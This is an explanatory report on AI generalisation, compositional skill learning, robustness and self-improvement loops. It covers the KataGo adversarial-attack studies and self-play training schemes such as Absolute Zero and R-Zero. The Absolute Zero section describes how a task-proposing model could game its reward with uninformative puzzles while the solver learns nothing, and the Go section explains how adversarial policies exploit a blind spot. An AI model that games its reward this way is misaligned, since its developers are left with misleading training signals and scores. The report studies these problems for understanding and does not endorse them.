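The mix of training subjects also affects performance, sometimes unpredictably. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports an experiment in which training on mathematics and logic puzzles together reduced a model's programming performance by 22.56%. Adding programming to the mix gave the best overall results. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares mathematics, programming, database queries and general questions. Training on one subject improved performance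 on another in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped with all the other subjects, but training on database queries made performance on mathematics slightly worse.

*Gym-V* (2026) found that broad training also transferred better than narrow training on visual problems. Models trained on one kind of visual problem sometimes learned a default strategy that was wrong for another kind. Skills can therefore transfer between subjects, but not reliably, so developers still have to choose a mixture of training tasks and test how it affects performance on everything else.

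### Learning to finish the job

Transfer within a subject seems more dependable. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large programming model, on 1,700 tasks built by experts at their company, Surge AI. Most of the tasks required a change to an existing program. The reward was the fraction of checks for the requested change that the new version passed, or zero if the change broke anything that had worked before.

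The model then improved on all six outside tests Mehta and colleagues tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Four of those tests came out after the company had collected the training tasks. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete software systems and can take many hours. The model finished five of the test's 20 projects, up from one, although it had never been trained on tasks that long.

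Mehta and colleagues also examined the model's failures before training. On one test, the typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the target checks. The model could build most of a feature, but it missed a requirement, tested only the cases it had already handled, or broke something else. It made these mistakes less often after training. Avoiding them depends more on careful work than on programming knowledge, which may be why the improvement carried over to longer projects. The company had earlier trained a different model on office work that included no software engineering, and that model's score on a programming test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

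A fairly small number of tasks improved the model's work on many others, which is encouraging for bootstrapping. But experts had to write those tasks and their hidden checks. The training worked because they defined finished work precisely enough for a program to reward it.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, thinks models transfer what they learn much less than their test scores imply. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, he describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When asked to fix that one, it apologises again and brings back the first. Models can go back and forth like this despite doing very well on hard tests.

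Sutskever tentatively offered two explanations for the gap between how models perform on tests and in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or the people who design the training may be aiming at the tests. Pretraining uses all the available data, so nobody has to think much about what to include. For reinforcement learning, companies have teams that build training environments, and a team that wants good scores on release day will naturally build environments that resemble the tests. If skills don't transfer well, a model trained this way will do much better on the tests than in ordinary use.

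Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's results depended less on practice in competitive programming. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

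The comparison illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, but it isn't evidence that the distinction explains the models' failures. Mehta and colleagues' model improved on tests that did not exist when the tasks were written, which is some evidence against the idea that training only prepares models for known tests. But these were all programming tests, so the results don't show that the model became better at work in general.

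Patel suggested that developers could either keep adding environments until the training covers most of what people want, or find a way of learning that gets more out of each environment. The first requires more human work for every new kind of skill. Sutskever prefers the second, and thinks people prove it is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Evolution may have supplied the eyesight and coordination, but it can't have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, which they also learn from far fewer examples than models need.

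### Can a neural network recombine what it knows?

A system whose skills transferred little to new domains could still become general if it could combine them. A person who knows how to boil, fry and season can cook dishes that nobody has shown them how to make. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that ordinary neural networks had no reliable way to combine skills in this way.

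Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example was language. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts in a different arrangement. They called this systematicity, and thought it showed that the mind works with symbols that keep their meaning wherever they appear. A neural network learns associations, and nothing about its design ensures that learning one of these sentences will let it understand the other. Someone could train it on both, but it would then learn each one separately.

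In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave a neural network practice at recombining words. Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* explains that they took a small, standard transformer with no training on text and taught it to interpret made-up languages. In one of these, "dax" meant a red dot and "fep" meant that the preceding dot should appear three times, so "dax fep" meant three red dots. The network saw a few phrases paired with the dots they described, then had to interpret new phrases. The words' meanings changed between exercises, so memorising them would not have helped.

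At its best, the network got every answer right, compared with about 81% for 25 human volunteers and 58% for GPT-4. With further training it could also copy the mistakes people tended to make. Lake said they had not needed to change the network's basic design and "just had to give it practice".

Lake and Baroni's result is good evidence that ordinary networks can be at least partly systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they had asked for a design that guarantees systematicity, whereas Lake and Baroni only trained a network to be systematic. The network learned to recombine things in the ways the researchers had chosen for its training, and it failed with longer sequences and with kinds of words that the training had not covered.

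### Teaching a model to combine skills

Later experiments test whether a language model can learn to combine skills by trial and error. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task that pretraining could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another reverses a string, so using both gives "saehit".

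Yuan and colleagues first taught the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does by itself. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Some copies practised single functions and others practised pairs. The test used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning, so the model had to combine skills it had only practised separately.

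Practice at single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but under 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. The copies that practised pairs also improved on longer chains, from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. Many of the earlier failures came from ignoring one of the functions. After practice with pairs, this mistake disappeared, and the most common failure was an error in applying a single function.

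Trial and error also mattered. Another copy, trained on the same pairs by imitating its own correct solutions, reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three.

The skill of combining functions even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned basic arithmetic for the puzzle solved about 17% of the three-number versions. Practice at combining string functions raised this to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. This practice helped only when the model already knew the arithmetic. A model that had practised combining string functions without learning the arithmetic failed completely.

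This experiment comes about as close as any to the hoped-for kind of bootstrapping. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and 390,625 chains of four, counting repeats, so a model that can generalize from pairs to longer chains needs far less teaching. The results are still modest. The model solved 30% of chains of three, whereas one that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would solve 73%.

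Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped them with chains of three to five parts, but only if they had first imitated some worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it made no difference, even though the models had all the separate skills. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that imitation teaches a model to combine skills and that reinforcement learning only maintains the ability. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough to teach this, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect.

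Yuan's model was probably pretrained on ordinary program code with many nested functions, which may be why it needed no worked examples. But Ma and Anand used models of the same kind, so this can't be the whole explanation. The question overlaps with the wider debate over whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining.

There is more agreement that practising skills separately is not enough for models to combine them. Yuan's single-function training showed this, and so did *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning. Models in *OMEGA* often scored above 69% on each of two skills after practising them, but then failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

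Combined practice also helps with mathematics problems, not just invented functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first supplied a number for the second. On problems with three parts, the smallest model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary training. The largest scored 78%, compared with 58%.

A model may combine the same skills well in one arrangement and badly in another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also studied Countdown, and found that models learn balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) before lopsided ones. The models remained unreliable at expressions such as 3 + (8 × (7 − 2)), where most of the operations are nested on the right.

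### Making hard lessons from easy ones

All these models needed somebody, or a program somebody wrote, to supply correct answers to the combined problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried to let the model supply its own. A model may be unable to solve a large problem but able to solve the small problems inside it. It can then use those solutions to teach itself the large one:

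1. People provide a way to split large problems into small ones and a rule for joining the answers.
2. The model answers the small problems.
3. The rule joins these into an answer to the large problem.
4. A filter removes examples that are likely to be wrong, without looking up the correct answer.
5. The model trains on the remaining examples until it can answer large problems directly. It also keeps practising the small ones.
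6. The improved model repeats the process with larger problems.

One of the tasks was addition, and the model could already add numbers of three to seven digits. It could combine sums such as 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377 by writing them side by side. Over eight rounds this extended the model's range to numbers of up to 23 digits. When the model instead guessed the answers to longer sums and trained on its guesses, it improved little or not at all.

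The task must have the right structure for this to work. The most basic requirement is that correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. In symbols, if *f* gives the correct answer to any problem and *A* is the joining rule, then a problem *x* with parts *x*₁ to *x*ₘ must satisfy

*A*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₘ)) = *f*(*x*)

Joining the answers to two smaller sums gives the wrong answer to the larger sum whenever a digit carries from one block of digits to the next. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 to 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, when the answer is 3405. Without a filter, such mistakes eventually ruined the training. Shin and colleagues filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, and the model still learned to solve such sums, perhaps because it had practised carrying within blocks.

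The model must also be good at the individual skills it combines. In another task, it found routes through a grid of connected rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy in single rooms ended up averaging 80.9% on grids of two to thirteen rooms, while one that started at 79.9% in single rooms ended up averaging 19.4% on the grids.

Shin and colleagues put an upper bound on the combined risk. If ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong and ξ is the chance that the rule would fail even with correct parts, the joined answer is wrong with probability at most ε + ξ. Whenever this total is smaller than the model's error rate on whole problems, the method gives better training answers than the model's own attempts at those problems. For example, if at least one part is wrong 10% of the time and the rule fails 5% of the time, at most 15% of the joined answers will be wrong. Those answers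 are still useful for training a model that gets 40% of whole problems wrong.

Finally, joining the parts has to produce every kind of answer the model will need. Shin and colleagues asked a model to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. Their rule joined two strings and took the longer of their two runs as the answer. But 01111 and 11200 together contain six 1s in a row, while the rule gives four. Filtering out cases where a run crossed the join didn't help here, because the rule could never produce an example with an answer longer than the runs in the parts. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

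The same strengths and limits appeared in more practical tasks. One model learned to write chains of computer commands, such as taking the first five lines of a file and then sorting them. It trained on chains of up to four commands and could also write chains of five and six. Averaged over chains of two to six commands, its accuracy was 88% when the commands had appeared in the training chains and 46% when it had only practised them separately.

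Another model answered questions such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, which required first identifying King George III and then finding the year of his death, 1820. The method helped, but even with the largest of three models, only 65% of the self-generated answers in the first round were correct.

A shorter account with the same title, *Compositional Self-Improvement*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, described the method as a way to overcome the limits of self-training. Shin and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the method often can't fully succeed alone. It may be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. On chains of five string functions, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning never found a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. A model first trained briefly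 on its own answers, only 77% of which were correct, found enough correct answers to improve steadily.

The method is a real case of bootstrapping, but people specified how to split each problem and join the answers. Shin and colleagues leave open how a system could discover these rules itself. People can easily provide them for sums, but doing so is much harder for writing a novel or running a company, where good parts alone don't make a good whole.

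### How errors build up over many steps

A system that combines its skills correctly can still fail at a long task because each step is another chance to make an error. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% when each step is 99% reliable and about 95% when each is 99.9% reliable. A difference in reliability that barely shows on a test of single skills can therefore greatly change how often a system finishes a long task.

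This also explains why the weaker route-finder did so badly. If errors in different rooms were independent, a model with 79.9% accuracy per room would get through thirteen rooms only 5% of the time, while one with 99.4% accuracy would do so 92% of the time.

Real errors are often related, which can make a chain of steps more or less reliable than it would be with independent errors. If any mistake ruins the result, Shin and colleagues' analysis implies that 50 steps with a 1% error rate each will fail between 1% and 50% of the time. The failure rate is about 39% if the errors are independent. It falls to 1% if they all happen in the same attempts, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the task, and rises to 50% if no two happen in the same attempt.

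The error rate falls if the system can notice its mistakes and try again. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and allows one more attempt. At 99% reliability, 1% of steps go wrong the first time. The check misses a tenth of these, or 0.1% of all steps. It catches the other 0.9%, and the second attempt fails on 1% of those, which adds 0.009%. The total error rate is about 0.11% instead of 1%.

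| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99%, with the check and one retry | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An imperfect check can help as much as making the system ten times more reliable, so models that make occasional mistakes may still be able to complete long tasks. People make plenty of mistakes too, but they reread their work and notice when something looks wrong.

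AI systems already use this kind of correction. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles in which each step can depend on the one before. The best systems in a 2025 competition proposed a solution, tested it against the examples and revised it, often many times. Vahdati and colleagues still considered compositional reasoning unsolved in February 2026, when the best score they reported was 84.6%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That score is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural networks can't combine what they know, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

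The programming model that Mehta and colleagues trained also learned to check its work better. It based its tests on the user's request instead of on what it had already written, so it was more likely to notice a missing requirement. It also finished in fewer steps, with the typical number falling from 150 to 98 on one evaluation, which leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong.

A retry helps only if the second attempt is likely to be better. The model in Sutskever's example recognized each bug when the user pointed it out, but still went back and forth between the same two mistakes. Some errors also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Retrying also requires a check that catches mistakes the model would miss. A model can test a puzzle solution against the examples provided, or run a program to see whether it works. Legal arguments and business plans have no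 comparably easy test, and a model that reviews its own draft may repeat the misunderstanding that produced it.

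## Do the resulting systems stay reliable in new conditions?

A system that checks its own work can still fail in situations its training never included. Go is a good test for such failures because the best programs are far stronger than any person and an attacker can only place stones or pass. KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did.

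### Losing to a bad player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas in ordinary self-play a program learns from both sides' moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

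The first attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. KataGo normally searches ahead, and each position it examines counts as one visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the unpatched version still lost 97.3% of its games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per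 move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72%.

Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misevaluates the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone.

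### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs against newly trained attackers. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added more practice positions to its training. In the second, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The third was a new program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual kind of network judging groups of stones by looking only at small areas of the board.

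| Program | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made the attacks harder but did not stop them. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The same attacker won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so looking further ahead gave some protection.

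Most of the reliable attacks on KataGo still used a ring. People see little difference between the rings and can easily explain the defence to a novice. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to slightly different ones. This is the failure to generalise that Chollet and Mugan described, and it happened in Go, the one game at which KataGo is superhuman.

Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions. Keeping the human games that AlphaGo Zero dropped would probably not have helped much, because good players rarely build such rings either. Practice against a wider variety of opponents is a more promising remedy. The nine rounds needed no human knowledge of Go, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

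This is a demanding standard of robustness. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as anyone knows, no one had exploited the weakness. Most software doesn't face an opponent that trains for months to defeat it. But an agent that handles money or private data may well attract such opponents, who need to find only one method that works.

### Getting easy questions right every time

General models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three close variants.

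The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, they averaged 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks, but not reliably. Small error rates add up across repeated tries and variants, just as they do over a long chain of steps.

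The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. People also sometimes miscount mugs. Still, a company that wants to automate a job should care more about the 86% than the 98%, because there may be nobody to notice an occasional wrong answer.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully from the wrong facts. This is another case of Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people, such as perception, are often hard for machines.

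### Games without instructions

*Humanity's First Exam* uses familiar tasks, while the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how models cope with unfamiliar ones. The test is a collection of small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, has at most seven kinds of action, and must find out what those actions do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

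The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with how many people need when they see the game for the first time, so a system that tries everything does badly. The designers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026 the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much higher score six months later, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on it in November.

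| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard scaffold, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, but it contains no hints about the games. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted scaffold reduced the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000 because the model could reuse earlier work.

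In July, OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly at these games, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the scaffold also dropped the earliest moves. Fixing both faults raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth of the previous amount.

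Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, improved the same model's performance with a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95% without any change to its weights. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

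A model's reliability in new conditions therefore depends heavily on the software people put around it. With different software, the same weights can score 13% or 95%. But building this software takes much less human input than engineering each skill. Nobody had to program the rules of any game, and a scaffold that preserves a model's reasoning is useful for almost any long task. The models themselves also improved, from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard scaffold in eight months.

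Weaker models seem to need more of this engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on a public leaderboard with an open-source model and a single graphics card. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design, training and how to run the model, rather than to any one component.

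A perfect score doesn't show how far the skill extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus welcomed the model's ability to build symbolic descriptions of the games, but said the key unknown was how robust that ability is, and expected trouble with open-ended work. A developer can also have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, after which the real test is no longer very new. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this has happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Gemini 3, a Google model, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the code wasn't in the prompt.

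Past test results give some reason for caution. In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reported top scores of over 96% on the first version, 84.6% on the second, and only 13% on a preview of the third. Systems did poorly on each new format at first, then improved. A model's first scores on a new format are therefore probably a better guide to how it handles the unexpected than its later scores.

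### Paid work

Freelance work is messier than solving puzzles. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

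That is very fast progress for 13 months, and it suggests that agents can now do some real work. But the best agent still falls short on nearly three in five projects. It could be very useful to clients, but relying on its work without checking it could be risky.

### What it took to make a car drive itself

Driving is a single application, and making it robust took many years. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By mid-2019, its software had driven 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 10 million on public roads. In 2025, its cars gave about 14 million rides.

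Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by a team at Waymo, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

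Those figures depend on a lot of human work. Waymo maps a city in detail and tests its cars there before it carries passengers. Remote staff respond when a car requests guidance in an unclear situation. This arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. The cars already had a rule to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's account they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent the remote staff requests for confirmation, and so many arrived at once that the replies came late. Some cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

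Each Waymo car could handle a dark traffic light, but the company had not prepared for a whole fleet meeting thousands of them at once. Practice with one car would not have revealed this problem. Engineers learned from the failure on real streets and made the cars more robust by updating the software so that they would act more decisively during a power cut.

### Does every application need its own failures?

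Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects the outside world to limit how fast many AI applications can improve. He discusses this view with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. A travel-booking agent, for instance, will fail in ways that only real bookings reveal. Developers have to wait for those failures, and customers may not want to suffer them.

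Narayanan thinks systems can sometimes learn to handle rare cases without engineers writing code for each one, but he expects that they will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. He also found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

Cotra replied that skill might transfer from areas where models can easily get a lot of practice, such as games, programming and simulations. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Developers would still need some real examples, but collecting them would not slow them down much.

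She also doubted that unreliability consists of countless separate faults. Models may lack just one or two skills, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If so, acquiring those skills would make a model more reliable at everything at once. Narayanan considered slow improvement more likely but agreed that it wasn't logically necessary.

Waymo's history partly supports each of them. Its cars did nearly all their practice in simulation, as Cotra would hope, but the company still needed years on the road. This is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, though, because Waymo started long before general models existed.

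Several observations would shift Narayanan's view. He proposed the first of these himself, and agreed when Cotra suggested the other three:

- a system that learns a real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, entirely or mostly in a laboratory
- an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell
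- a general personal assistant that works well without special preparation by 2025 or 2026
- evidence that AI companies are letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

Some of this has partly happened. GPT-6 Astra, which handles apartment searches and tax forms, comes close to the assistant Cotra described. The scores on *Humanity's First Exam* and the Remote Labor Index suggest that such an assistant is not yet dependable enough to work unsupervised.

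Cotra named transfer as one observation that might distinguish their views, but didn't say what result would make her give up her own. She did say she would be wrong if developers had to gather billions of examples for each job. She would prefer that world, because the dangers would appear first in smaller forms and people would have many chances to respond.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives some support to her view, since models learned games they had never seen. But the games are simulations that are easy to run and where mistakes hurt nobody, so success at them doesn't show that the skill carries over to a law office. The transfer studies on programming and office work are closer to real work, though they also relied on tasks with clear scoring rules. A better test would be whether a model can do well on the Remote Labor Index without having practised anything like freelance work. Cotra pointed out that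 outsiders can't run such a test properly, because they don't know what the companies have trained their models on.

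## Can AI systems produce their own training signal?

Developers would need to collect far fewer examples of real work if a model could set its own exercises and mark them. Most attempts to build such a system follow the same loop:

1. The system proposes a task.
2. It attempts the task, usually several times.
3. Something checks the attempts.
4. Training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.
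5. The improved system starts again with new tasks.

AlphaZero already produced its own training signal through self-play, but language models have no game rules to supply tasks and check answers, so researchers have to find a substitute. Early loops automated only the attempts, and people still had to supply the questions and answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces these loops back to STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats.

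### A model that writes its own programming puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, automated the tasks as well. A single language model proposes puzzles and solves them, and Python, an ordinary programming language, does the checking. Each puzzle comes from a program *p*, an input *i*, and the output *o* that the program produces from that input, so *o* = *p*(*i*). The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one:

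- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 5, and has to predict the output, 11.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 11, and has to find an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use software packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. For abduction, it accepts any input that produces the right output, since more than one may do so. For example, 3 and −3 have the same square.

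The solver earns 1 for a right answer, and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on *r̄*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- if *r̄* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − *r̄*.

A puzzle the solver gets right once in ten attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.9, while one it gets right five times in ten earns 0.5. A puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. The proposer earns the most from puzzles the solver gets right only occasionally, so the puzzles should get harder as the solver improves.

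The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the loop could have started without it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small programming model. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it had practised only programming puzzles. The best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people had used 57,000 of them, and its combined average was 1.8 points lower.

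The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned Python, English and a good deal of mathematics in pretraining. The amount learned beforehand seems to matter, because larger models gained more from the loop. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. A model from another family, which started out much worse at programming, gained only 3.2 points.

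People also chose the three kinds of puzzle and the reward. *SPICE* (2025) argues that this reward wrongly assumes difficult puzzles are useful, and reports better results from rewarding puzzles on which the solver's answers vary most. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows that a clever enough proposer could keep earning rewards while the solver learned nothing useful.

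For example, the proposer could write a program that scrambles a long number in a complicated way and returns only the last digit. A solver that couldn't follow the scrambling would still guess correctly about one time in ten. The proposer would then receive a reward of about 0.9 for a puzzle from which the solver learns nothing.

### Checking answers by a vote

Python can't mark a mathematics question written in English unless somebody supplies the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the checker with a vote. They made two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If *p̂* is the share of the ten answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

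1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|

minus a penalty for wording a question too much like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven answers agreed, and trains the Solver on them. Then the next round begins.

The project page for *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores for two sizes of model:

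| Stage | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| After questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Both models made at least three quarters of their total gain in the first round. The smaller of the two fell to a score of 46.5 in the fourth round. A third, much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, started to get worse after the first round.

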